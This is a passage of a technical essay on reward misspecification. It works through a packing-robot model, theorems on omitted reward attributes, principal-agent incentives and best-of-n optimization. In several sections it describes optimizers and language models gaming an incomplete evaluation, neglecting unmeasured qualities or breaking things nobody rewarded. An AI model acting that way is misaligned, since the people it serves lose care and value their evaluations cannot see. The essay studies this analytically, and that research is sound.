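While speed doubles from 2 to 4, care stays at 2, because the robot uses spare budget for the extra speed. At speed 4 the spare budget is gone, and any further increase in speed reduces care. Along this boundary, care falls by 2ˣ⁻ʸ units per unit of speed. This rate rises from 4 to 19 as care falls, so the last quarter of a unit of speed lowers care from 2 to 0. That quarter adds the same reward as any earlier one.

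Suppose the designer stops her tests at speed 3.9. The robot's speed has nearly doubled, and a chart of care against speed is a flat line at 2. We can infer from her not mentioning care that she is content with it at 2, but not whether she would accept 1. If she extended the flat line, she would wrongly predict that care stays at 2 as speed increases. The unused budget would have been more informative, because it fell from 12 units to almost none over the same runs. A real robot has rough equivalents that she could log, such as the seconds it spends waiting between boxes.

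The flat stretch depends on where the robot starts and on the robot being efficient. If it starts at speed 3 and care 3, care begins to fall at a speed of about 3.6. A learning algorithm that tries things at random may become careless while it still has time to spare, since carelessness doesn't reduce its reward. The final state, speed 4.25 and care 0, is the same in all these cases. The true value there is lower than at speed 4 but still slightly higher than at the start, so deciding whether the designer should regret the whole run takes a separate argument.

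### The cheapest value

Theorem 1 assumes that every attribute uses up some of the budget, but most things an engineer leaves out of a reward don't. For example, brighter lamps may help the robot's camera or dazzle it, and the colour of the ceiling makes no difference.

To cover these cases, let x stand for the mentioned variables and z for one unmentioned variable, and let C(x, z) be what it takes to achieve x when the omitted variable has the value z. C still rises with x, but now it may rise or fall with z. The standard tool for maximizing R(x) subject to C(x, z) ≤ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, a number μ that measures how much extra reward the optimizer could get from slightly more budget. At the best state, small changes in the variables do not improve

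R(x) − μC(x, z).

Since z does not appear in R, the derivative of this expression with respect to z is −μ ∂C/∂z, where ∂C/∂z is the extra budget that one more unit of z requires. When μ is above zero, optimization pushes z down if another unit uses budget and up if another unit frees budget, so z can settle only where ∂C/∂z is zero or at a bound.

Adapting the proof of Theorem 1 gives the same result without calculus. Suppose the robot could achieve the same x with fewer resources by changing z. It could then use the resources it saved to increase x, so its current state is not optimal. When optimization ends, each omitted variable therefore has the value that minimizes the resources needed for the rewarded variables. Theorem 1 covers the case in which this is always the lowest value.

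A real robot has several budgets, including time, battery and floor space. Each has its own multiplier, and their pressures on an omitted variable add up. If raising the variable saves time but drains the battery, the optimizer may therefore raise or lower it, depending on which of the two is scarcer.

#### Variables that compete with the reward

Care in packing is the simple case. Extra care takes time at every level of care, so optimization reduces care until it reaches a bound. The vase on the straight path is similar, except that it is either intact or broken, and the robot can break it only once.

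The word "extreme" can mislead, because whether it means high or low depends on how one describes the variable. The model treats variables as goods, so the unmentioned ones fall. An engineer might instead measure bads, such as her robot's noise or the scuffs it leaves on the floor, and these rise as far as the motors or the length of the shift allow. To predict where such a variable will end up, she needs to know its physical limit, which she may never have had a reason to find out.

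#### Variables with a cheapest value in the middle

Suppose people keep the lamps at 80% brightness, the robot's camera works best at 60%, and the robot moves 400 − 0.02(b − 60)² boxes an hour at brightness b. At 80%, it moves 8 fewer boxes an hour than it would at 60%. If the robot can control the lamps, it will dim them to about 60% and leave them there.

The pressure weakens as the lamps get closer to 60%. Going from 80% to 70% gains 6 boxes an hour, but going from 70% to 60% gains only 2. A weak optimizer might stop at 65%, where it loses half a box an hour. So a variable of this kind tends to end up near a moderate optimum but not exactly at it, whereas a variable that competes for time is under pressure until it reaches its limit.

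However, the robot settles on 60% because of its camera, not because anyone chose that brightness. If the company fits the robot with an infrared camera that works better without the lamps' heat, the optimal brightness becomes zero, and the robot turns the lamps off even though the reward function is the same. An engineer therefore can't assume from the first robot that the second will keep the lamps at a moderate brightness.

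In the ranking system, C is a sum of squares, which is smallest at zero. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity below 0, even if negative diversity (such as actively repetitive content) is possible. This formula satisfies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that C increases with every attribute, but only where the attributes are positive.

#### Variables that help the reward

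Some omitted variables go up because raising them frees resources for the rewarded ones. If dust on the floor slows the robot's wheels, the robot may move more boxes by sweeping its own path. It will sweep until another minute of sweeping loses as many boxes as it gains, which will usually leave the path clean and the corners of the room dusty. The owner gets cleaner floors without asking for them, but the same mechanism can also raise variables she wants kept low, such as her electricity bill if faster motors draw more current.

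#### Variables that nothing connects

If changing z makes no difference to C, as with the vase in the far corner, the pressure is zero at every value, so optimization doesn't favor one value over another. Some of these variables must still take a value, such as the position of the robot's spare arm while it drives. That value will come from the manufacturer's default setting, the random numbers a learning program started with, or whatever the robot happened to do when it first succeeded. Two robots trained on the same reward may therefore hold their arms differently. An arm can end up sticking straight out this way, so an extreme value doesn't prove there was pressure.

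The same thing happens when the budget isn't tight. If there are only 300 boxes to move in an hour, the robot can finish by the straight path past the vase (400 an hour) or by the detour (360 an hour). Unless the reward favours finishing early, μ is zero and the robot has no reason to prefer either route.

Outside causes can also hold a variable in place. For example, a cleaner may repair each evening any damage the robot did to the floor that day. Neth allows that an optimizer may lack the control to push unmentioned features to their minimum, but he thinks it unwise to trust that this will always be the case.

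### How much the word "often" covers

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, claimed only that an optimizer will "often" set unconstrained variables to extreme values. The cases above suggest that for this to happen, the variable must use up or free something scarce, and the optimization must push it in the same direction over its whole range. Both conditions are common, since almost everything takes time, but an engineer can check them one variable at a time.

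A stronger claim appears on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* states that the best solution to any given problem "tends to occur at the extremes", and cites Russell's sentence and the fundamental theorem of linear programming. That theorem applies when the reward and all the constraints are linear. If such a problem has a best solution and its variables can't go below zero, then at least one best solution lies at a corner of the attainable region, where no more variables can be above zero than there are other constraints. So a robot with one hour to divide among ten activities, each with a fixed reward per minute, can do no better than to spend the entire hour on one of them.

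This supports Russell when returns are steady, but it no longer applies when they diminish. The ranking system's best state then splits the budget equally between two rewarded attributes, at 7.1 each, and the lamps settle at 60%. Both solutions are still at the limits of what the system can do, so "extreme" describes the state as a whole, but not necessarily each variable in it. Diminishing returns make less difference for an omitted variable that competes with the reward, because that variable brings no return at all.

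### Paying for half of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the source of the economists' result about jobs that are only partly measurable. It also shows when paying for the measured work increases effort on the unmeasured work instead of reducing it. Its main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on the basic skills that the tests cover and t₂ her effort on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Her personal cost of effort is C(t₁, t₂), and the school pays her α for each unit of t₁.

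If she does some of both, she chooses the amounts so that

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs to her of slightly more of each. The last bit of tested teaching costs her what it pays. The last bit of untested teaching costs her nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like to work up to a point, so she teaches some thinking skills without pay. The second condition is the same as the one that fixed the lamps. Unpaid effort settles where it is cheapest, given the amount of paid effort.

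When the school raises α, the teacher does more t₁, and C₂ has to stay at zero. Differentiating that condition gives

dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂.

C₂₂ is positive because each further hour is harder than the last, so whether time on thinking skills rises or falls depends on the sign of C₁₂, which measures how much harder it becomes to teach them as tested teaching increases. If C₁₂ is positive, the two kinds of teaching are substitutes, and the incentive draws effort away from thinking skills. With C₁₂ = 0.5 and C₂₂ = 1, each extra hour on tested skills reduces time on thinking skills by half an hour. If C₁₂ is negative, the two are complements, and with C₁₂ = −0.5 and the same C₂₂, each extra hour on tested skills adds half an hour on thinking skills. This could happen if a teacher who reads more stories with her class to prepare for a reading test finds it easier to start a discussion.

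Holmstrom and Milgrom then work out how much the school should pay:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of slightly more of each kind of teaching, r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the test scores. When the two kinds of teaching are substitutes, the second term in the numerator subtracts the value of the thinking skills lost to the incentive. Suppose thinking skills are worth three times as much as basic ones, with B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 3. If C₁₂ = 0.5 and C₂₂ = 1, the numerator is −0.5, so the formula gives a negative payment, which would reward lower scores. A teacher can lower her pupils' scores without any effort, so the sensible payment is zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

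The sharpest result is for tasks that are perfect substitutes, meaning the worker cares about his total effort but not how he divides it among them. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether her contractor finishes on time but not whether he is courteous, helpful and attentive to detail. On a fixed wage, he is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as she likes. If she adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, he stops putting any effort into the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the job is worthless without that effort, so her best contract has no bonus. A tiny bonus has this effect because the contractor has no opposing preference, and one second per trip was enough to break the vase for the same reason.

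The evidence for the theory is indirect. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and often come with close monitoring of quality. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Both patterns fit the theory, but they are patterns in the contracts employers chose and don't directly show that workers' effort shifted.

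Complementarity can protect an omitted variable only if some amount of that variable saves resources, as tidy shelves save a packer time. The teacher does some untested teaching even without pay because she prefers a moderate amount to none, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute uses up budget at every level. Even if speed reduced the budget needed for extra care, so that C₁₂ was negative, care would still end at its lower bound, because extra care would still use some budget.

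*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places both models in one family and defines substitutes and complements in the same way, by whether effort on one task raises or lowers the marginal cost of effort on another. A robot has no personal cost of effort, but limits on its time, energy and computing play the same role. An engineer can often measure these limits better than an employer can measure what a worker finds tiresome.

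### When the reward is only part of what drives behaviour

The teacher has some interest in thinking skills whatever the school pays her. The robot described so far has no such interest, but a language model first trained on human writing may have some. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to that situation.

Wang and Huang model an AI system that spreads a fixed budget of effort among N qualities of its output, of which an evaluation covers K. Quality i has weight wᵢ for the designer and rᵢ in the evaluation. They assume the system behaves as if it were maximizing a mixture of the two, with weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on a covered quality and only (1 − λ)wᵢ on an uncovered one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's aims, drives the behaviour. They prove that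 an uncovered quality never gets more effort than the designer would have given it, and generally gets less.

How much less effort an uncovered quality gets depends on λ and on how much the first bit of effort improves it. Suppose the designer values two qualities equally and the evaluation covers only one, at the correct weight. If quality grows as the square root of effort, the uncovered one gets half of the effort at λ = 0, 20% at λ = 0.5 and about 1% at λ = 0.9. It gets some effort at any λ below 1, because quality rises very steeply with the first bit of effort. If quality instead grows as log(1 + effort) and the budget is one unit, the uncovered quality gets no effort once λ reaches 0.5. Theorem 1's result is the limit in both cases as λ approaches 1.

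A system that gives some weight to the omitted variable may neglect it moderately or completely, and predicting which requires knowing λ. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they don't report any measurements.

Wang and Huang also claim that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable, and the axioms are indeed mild. But their result also relies heavily on an assumption outside the axioms, that each quality depends only on the effort put into it. With a limited budget, more effort on one quality then leaves less for the others. They concede that uncovered qualities may "free-ride" on covered ones, as when more careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They argue, plausibly but without proof, that this weakens the distortion without removing it, as long as some uncovered qualities are imperfectly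 correlated with all the covered ones. How much optimization it takes to do damage depends partly on how hard it is in practice to separate the things people value from the things they reward.

Wang and Huang's other theorem concerns the number of omitted variables. They assume that each of an AI system's tools adds at least one new quality to get right, and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools each add another. If a fifth of the pairs interact, ten tools add at least 19 qualities and twenty tools at least 58. If evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, it will cover a shrinking share of these qualities. They borrow the assumption about pairs from software engineering, where the lines of communication between modules multiply in the same way. They propose testing the prediction by giving one model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring the qualities that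 the evaluation omits, but they have not run the experiment.

The assumption is easy to believe in the engineer's case. Once she connects her robot to the building's network, the lamps, doors and heating could all lengthen or shorten its trips by a second, and some will matter only in combination, such as a door that stays open while the heating is on. Her predictions about them for the unconnected robot no longer hold.

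## Judging whether the movement does harm

The packing robot that gets no reward for care ends at speed 4.25 and care 0, the lowest care can go. The engineer may still be better off than before she switched the robot on. To find out, she has to compare the final state with the one she started from. To find out how much she lost by leaving care out of the reward, she has to compare the final state with the best state she could have had. A robot can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

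### The ranking system from two starting points

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's ranking system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement. Wherever it starts, it ends at a true total of 14.1, which is 5.9 below the best attainable total of 20.

Whether the users end up worse off depends on where the attributes start. Suppose revenue and engagement begin at 2, and diversity and well-being at 6. The squares add up to 80, under the limit of 100, so this state is attainable. It is worth 16, and the system leaves the users 1.9 points worse off. If the attributes begin at half those values, a state worth 8, the same final state leaves the users 6.1 points better off. Diversity and well-being end at zero in both cases.

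The route from (2, 2, 6, 6) is also informative. Suppose the system wastes nothing and treats the two rewarded attributes alike, and the two omitted ones alike. It then passes through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
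| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system passes through the best possible state and keeps going. By the time true value is back at 16, the system has collected 99% of the available reward, and collecting the last 1% lowers true value for the users by 1.9 points. From (1, 1, 3, 3), the same kind of path peaks at 18.8 before falling to 14.1. A designer who compared only the start and end of that path would see an improvement and miss the 4.7 points lost after the peak.

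### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an incomplete reward can cause a loss of any size. Their term for this is "u-costly", where u is some level of true value. Optimization is u-costly if true value ends at u or lower on every path that brings the reward to its highest attainable level. (If the reward only keeps returning towards that level without settling there, true value need only keep returning to u or lower.)

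The theorem has two halves, joined by "if and only if":

- The set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every real number u.
- For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy reward based on J < L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

A set of states is compact if it includes its own edges and does not go on forever in any direction. The set of states that are within the budget and worth at least u always includes its edges, because U and C are continuous. It is therefore compact exactly when changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or makes the state worth less than u. The packing robot's world meets this condition. Speed and care must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so neither can exceed 4.32. A state worth at least u must then have both speed and care above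 u − 4.32, which confines it to a finite region.

The proof that compactness leads to harm is short:

1. Choose any u. Among the states that the budget allows and that are worth at least u, one has the highest reward, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. Call it p.
2. Starting from p, trade a little of the unmentioned attribute k for more of a rewarded one, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The new state has a higher reward than p, and it is attainable if the lower bound of k leaves enough room.
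3. The highest attainable reward is therefore above anything available among the states worth at least u. As the robot's reward approaches that maximum, the robot has to leave those states, and true value drops below u.

For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that compactness fails for some u. They construct a proxy reward and a path on which the reward rises as high as it can while true value keeps returning to at least u.

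Step 2 is where the lower bounds matter. The definition of compactness ignores them, and they enter the theorem only through B. The bound on a single unmentioned attribute has to be low enough, and any unmentioned attribute will do. For the packing robot, B is the level of care at which the fastest attainable robot is worth exactly u:

| True value u | B, the threshold for care's lower bound |
|---|---|
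| 6 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.26 |
| 0 | −4.32 |
| −100 | −104.32 |

Care cannot go below 0 in this example. Because 0 is under the threshold of 2, the robot is certain to end at a value below 6, and because 0 is above −0.26, it does not end below 4. The loss could be arbitrarily large only if care could fall without limit, and the engineer would have to decide whether that makes sense. A robot that packs with no care might still do worse by throwing the boxes, but there is a limit to how badly it can treat a box.

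The ranking system fits the theorem less well than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. They attribute the fall in its true value to Theorem 2, but the theorem requires a constraint that rises with every attribute, and a sum of squares falls as a negative attribute rises toward zero. Even if diversity could fall to −50, true value would still end at 14.1, and lowering the bound further wouldn't reduce it. The users who started at (2, 2, 6, 6) do lose out, but simple arithmetic shows this without the theorem.

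### What compactness depends on

In Neth's example of a world without compactness, two goods x and y satisfy x + y ≤ 5, and true value is x + 2y. Giving up a unit of x always allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so a designer who rewards only y gets exactly what she wants. If neither good can fall below −10, the optimizer chooses x = −10 and y = 15, the best attainable state, with a value of 20.

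However, if she rewards only x, the optimizer chooses x = 15 and y = −10, for a value of −5, and the result gets worse without limit as the lower bound on y falls. A lack of compactness therefore doesn't guarantee safety. When compactness holds, every choice of which attributes to omit is unsafe, but when it fails, some choices may be harmless and others disastrous.

The two goods lack diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra true value from slightly more of it, divided by the extra budget this takes. They prove that compactness holds under three conditions. First, as an attribute increases, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero. Second, true value and budget use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes. Third, an extra unit of any attribute always takes at least some fixed minimum of budget.

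The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's weekly digest, combined these conditions with low enough lower bounds to list when the AI system would be worse than no system. The listed conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The packing robot's world breaks the third condition, because extra care takes almost no budget when care is very low, but it is still compact.

### The reviewers' complaint

In a public review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's NeurIPS paper, one reviewer thought that the assumptions of strict increase, under which people want more of every attribute and every attribute uses up budget, were "doing a lot of work" that the paper did not discuss. The reviewer restated each result in ordinary language. In this version, Theorem 2 is nearly circular, since it becomes the claim that moving arbitrarily far does unlimited damage unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without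 unlimited damage.

This is a fair description of the theorem, but the theorem still has some use. Step 2 of the proof uses a budget argument to get from a fact about the set of good states to a fact about where an optimizer goes, and that argument depends on the assumptions the reviewer singled out. Those assumptions are also restrictive. For example, people want the lamps at 80% brightness and no brighter, so the model can cover lamps only if the attribute is closeness to 80%. The reviewer asked for a simpler model with a linear true objective and a convex constraint, and raised the score to 7 when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed. The ranking system in the published paper has this form.

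Another reviewer said the paper assumed without justification that U is continuous and strictly increasing, and asked how the model related to established ones. A third disagreed with the whole approach. This reviewer argued that engineers build systems for particular tasks and test each objective until the system performs acceptably, whereas the model seems to assume a machine that can do anything. The reviewer added that people's preferences over broad matters may not reduce to a single number, because some options are not comparable. The first objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now, when companies sell general-purpose systems, but the second is as strong as it was. Shah, in the discussion below his newsletter, also doubted that maximizing expected utility is a good model of what AI systems do by default, though he granted that this was probably a minority view.

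NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which explains the decision to accept the paper, repeats the worries about real-world applicability and about conditions that were "not very transparent". It concludes that the value of formalizing "accepted lore" outweighed the doubts about applicability, and that the planned revisions would make the conditions clearer.

### Neth's two objections to compactness

Neth asks when optimizing a proxy makes things worse, and he thinks compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition for determining this.

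Theorem 2 is too weak because the lower bound may be too high for the harm to happen. If the packing robot starts at speed 2 and care 2, its world is compact and care falls to 0, yet true value rises from 4 to 4.25. The table of thresholds shows that care would have had to fall below −0.26 to leave the engineer worse off. Theorem 2 therefore shows only that an incomplete reward would do harm if the bounds were low enough, which is of little use to an engineer whose variables have ordinary physical limits.

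The compactness assumption is too strong because it rules out any true objective that has a worst possible value. If that value is 0, the set of states worth at least 0 contains every state, including those with arbitrarily low attributes, so it is unbounded and cannot be compact. But an incomplete reward can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth also notes that unbounded true objectives cause their own problems in theories of decision-making under uncertainty.

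His example changes only the scale. Suppose the engineer values speed and care at σ(x + y), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps every number to one between 0 and 1. She ranks any two states exactly as she did when their value was x + y, and the robot does the same thing as before. If it starts at (3, 3), the new value falls from 0.998 to 0.986. But the new value can never fall below 0, so compactness now fails. Whether the condition holds thus depends on the scale she uses to express her preferences, and she may never have had a reason to choose one.

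Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to characterize unlimited losses, which are impossible when value has a floor, so they were right to exclude that case from Theorem 2. Neth objects to using the theorem as a general explanation of why proxies fail, which is how people tend to use it.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. The weaker, Minimal Balance, holds if in every attainable state with the highest true value, some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. Since optimization drives all the unmentioned attributes to their lower bounds, it cannot reach the best state when this condition holds. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed sum, where the reward represents only some of them and a fair settlement would not leave the others with nothing.

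Minimal Balance can fail, and then leaving a variable out of the reward does no harm. Neth gives a case that amounts to a packing robot for which care takes up eight times as much of the budget and speed counts double. With x for speed and y for care, the constraint becomes 2ˣ + 8 × 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true value becomes 2x + y. The best attainable state has care at 0 and speed at 3.58, and optimizing a reward for speed alone leads to the same state. This world is compact, so compactness does not imply Minimal Balance.

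The stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound and the starting state is better than every attainable state in which that attribute is at its lower bound. If it holds, a strong enough optimizer is certain to make things worse. The university department in Neth's example meets the condition if no number of papers could make up for research of minimal significance.

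For the packing robot, Actual Balance correctly predicts whether true value falls from each start. Attainable states with care at 0 are worth at most 4.25. A start at (3, 3) is worth 6, so the condition holds, and true value falls. A start at (2, 2) is worth 4, so the condition fails, and true value rises.

Actual Balance can miss harm when a reward omits more than one attribute. In the ranking system, the users start at (2, 2, 6, 6), which is worth 16 to them, and end with 14.1. But a state with diversity at 0 and the other three attributes at 5.8 is worth 17.3, as is one with well-being at 0 instead, so neither attribute alone meets the condition, although losing both does harm. The test works here if it instead requires the start to be better than every attainable state with all the unmentioned attributes at their lower bounds, since the best of those is worth 14.1.

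Neth also defines two measures of loss that match the engineer's two comparisons. Ideal proxy loss is the best attainable true value minus the final true value, and actual proxy loss is the initial true value minus the final true value.

| Case | Start | End | Best | Ideal loss | Actual loss | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing robot from (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.4 | 1.75 | Holds |
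| Packing robot from (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.4 | −0.25 | Fails |
| Ranking from (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | 14.1 | 20 | 5.9 | 1.9 | Fails |
| Ranking from (1, 1, 3, 3) | 8 | 14.1 | 20 | 5.9 | −6.1 | Fails |

Ideal loss measures how much the engineer would gain if the reward included the missing term. Measuring care and rewarding it correctly would be worthwhile if the effort, in the same units, came to less than 2.4, even in the case where the incomplete reward left her slightly better off.

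Both conditions require less from the engineer than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on the order in which she ranks states. Neth adds that the order need not be complete, which partly answers the reviewer who doubted that preferences reduce to a number. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because once we know that optimization will drive care to 0, saying that every state with no care is worse than the present one is nearly the same as saying that optimization will do harm. It is still useful because it replaces a hard question about her whole objective with one she can probably answer, which is whether any packing speed the robot can reach would persuade her to accept no care at all.

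Neth states that these results are about the long run. Under Actual Balance, true value can rise at first or fall from the beginning, and predicting which would take stronger assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

### Rewards that mention everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that the result can still be bad even if the engineer finds every omitted variable and adds a term for each. They adapt Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to what they call tradeoff proxies, which Neth had suggested studying. These rewards rise with every attribute that people value, as the true objective does, and can differ from it only in the rates at which they trade one attribute for another.

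In their example, an agent runs a restaurant. It buys the ingredients, prepares the meals, and has accurate data on the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Its reward rises with both. With a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. For every point on the curve of best combinations, some reward that rises with both quantities is highest at exactly that point. One of these rewards leads the agent to give up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

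Theorem 6.1 gives the general result, which requires the attainable states to form a bounded set. Call a state efficient if no attainable state (or limit of attainable states) has more of one attribute without having less of another. For any level η between the lowest and highest true values, some tradeoff proxy brings true value to η or below if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less. For a proxy to do this, Cross and colleagues require the expected true value to end at or below η as optimization strength grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimizer is used.

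A state with the highest reward must be efficient, because any improvement on it would have a higher reward. To prove the converse, Cross and colleagues start from the efficient state that they want the optimizer to choose. No attainable state is better than this one in every respect, so they can draw a surface that touches the attainable region only at that state, and build a reward that is constant along the surface and higher beyond it. The chosen state then has a higher reward than any other attainable state. Because this reward is built to select a particular state, the proof gives no reason to think an engineer would write it by accident.

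The efficient states also limit the damage. The packing robot's least valuable efficient states are the two ends of its curve, each worth 4.25, so no tradeoff proxy can do worse than that, and some lead to one of those ends. A tradeoff proxy never leads the robot to its worst attainable state, with no speed and no care, because any reward that rises with both attributes ranks every other state above it. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst state only if there is an attainable state that no other state matches or beats on every attribute, and that does not match or beat any other state on every attribute. They draw a rhombus with two such corners and describe the shape as possible but not very natural.

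Theorem 6.1 shows only that bad tradeoff proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the probability of getting one is a separate question, and that answering it would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible reward. Assuming that training favours simple functions doesn't settle the question, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and one can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes by choosing the language.

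The same caution applies to Cross and colleagues' other two results, which concern rewards that agree with people's values almost everywhere. In one, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting in which two trains crash, 0. If a reward copies the first three values exactly but gives the crash 1.0, a strong optimizer will choose the crash. The other result concerns a continuous world. Cross and colleagues prove that for any test of whether a reward is close to people's values on nearly all states, some reward passes and still leads to the worst state, because it can have a very thin spike there. They concede that the spike is not particularly natural.

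If a test covered every state and showed that the reward is never wrong by more than α, the state the reward ranks highest would be worth at most 2α less than the best one. Passing a test on a sample of states, even a very large sample, gives no such guarantee.

### What omission adds to wrong weights

An omission is a wrong weight, namely zero, so one might ask why it deserves a separate argument. The packing robot allows a direct comparison. Suppose the engineer rewards w × speed + care, when the correct w is 1:

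| Weight on speed relative to care | Speed | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Care omitted | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If she gets the weight on care wrong by a factor of two, she ends up less than 0.2 worse off. If the robot starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6 to her, it leaves her worse off only if her weight is wrong by more than a factor of four. So a reward that includes care with the wrong weight can be nearly as good as the correct one, whereas omitting care has the same effect as the worst possible error in its weight.

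A positive weight limits what the robot will give up. If speed has ten times the weight of care, the robot gives up at most ten units of care for each unit of speed, but if the reward has no term for care, there is no limit. The difference would be greater if care had no lower bound, because overweighting speed a thousandfold would then end at a true value of −1.3, while omitting care would lower true value forever. Any positive weight on the vase, however small, is also enough to make the robot go around it when there is time for the detour, as when it has only 300 boxes to move in an hour.

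How much protection a small weight gives depends on the shape of the tradeoff. The packing robot has to give up more and more care for each further gain in speed, so moderate errors in the weights do little harm. Suppose instead that two goods, x and y, trade one for one within a fixed total of 5, and that people want some of each, with a true value of √x + √y. The best split is 2.5 each, worth 3.16. A reward of 1.01x + y weights the goods almost equally, but the optimizer puts everything into x, for a true value of 2.24. It would do the same if the reward left out y.

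Weighting attributes wrongly can be a worse mistake than omitting some of them. If the ranking system's designers reward all four attributes but give revenue ten times the weight of the others, true value ends at 12.8. If they omit diversity and well-being but weight the other two correctly, it ends at 14.1. Too low a weight was also a more common serious fault than omission in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues surveyed.

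A small weight can also have a different effect from no weight in short runs but the same effect in longer ones. Suppose the vase is worth 500 boxes to the engineer, who set the penalty for breaking it at 50. The straight path gains 40 boxes an hour, so the penalty protects the vase in shifts shorter than an hour and a quarter, while a robot with no penalty breaks it even then. In shifts between an hour and a quarter and twelve and a half hours, both robots wrongly break the vase, since it is worth more than the boxes they gain.

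## Estimating how much optimization it takes

An engineer may stop her optimizer before it reaches its limit, so she needs to know when the harm starts as well as the final outcome. For the packing robot that gets no reward for care, true value starts at 4, rises to 6 when speed reaches 4, and ends at 4.25. Care starts to fall only after the robot has gained 89% of the extra speed available to it, so all the harm comes in the last 11%.

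### The same robot with a cruder search

That path belongs to an efficient robot, which gives up care only when it has to. Suppose the robot instead tries n settings at random, drawn evenly from all those that fit its budget, and keeps the fastest. The usual name for this is best-of-n sampling. Averaged over many repetitions, it gives these results:

| Settings tried | KL divergence | Speed | Care | True value |
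|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.62 | 1.34 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.10 | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.21 | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value peaks just under 5, after ten or twenty tries, and never gets near 6. Care falls from the beginning because faster settings leave less budget for it. The two robots have the same reward and budget and end in the same place, but they run into trouble at different points because they search differently.

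The cruder search has one advantage for the engineer, which is that ten random tries are enough, on average, to show her that care falls as speed rises. The efficient robot's care stayed at 2 for most of its run, so she got no warning from it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of optimization strength in experiments on language models. It compares how likely each behaviour is after optimization with how likely it was before, and it is zero if nothing has changed. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so each tenfold increase in the number of tries adds about 2.3 nats once n is large.

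### Things that are hard to pull apart

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that their robot can change any attribute freely within its budget. A serious objection is that a real agent chooses actions, not states, and has far fewer actions available than there are things people value. Each action changes many valued things at once, and over the states that are easy to reach, those things tend to rise and fall together. It is often hard to raise one without raising another, and harder still to raise two while a third stays low. The more of them the reward includes, the more skill an agent needs to raise those without raising the rest.

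On this view, a weak optimizer can do well with an incomplete reward because it hasn't found a way to get the rewarded things without the unrewarded ones. The tolerable error in the reward therefore shrinks as the optimizer becomes more capable.

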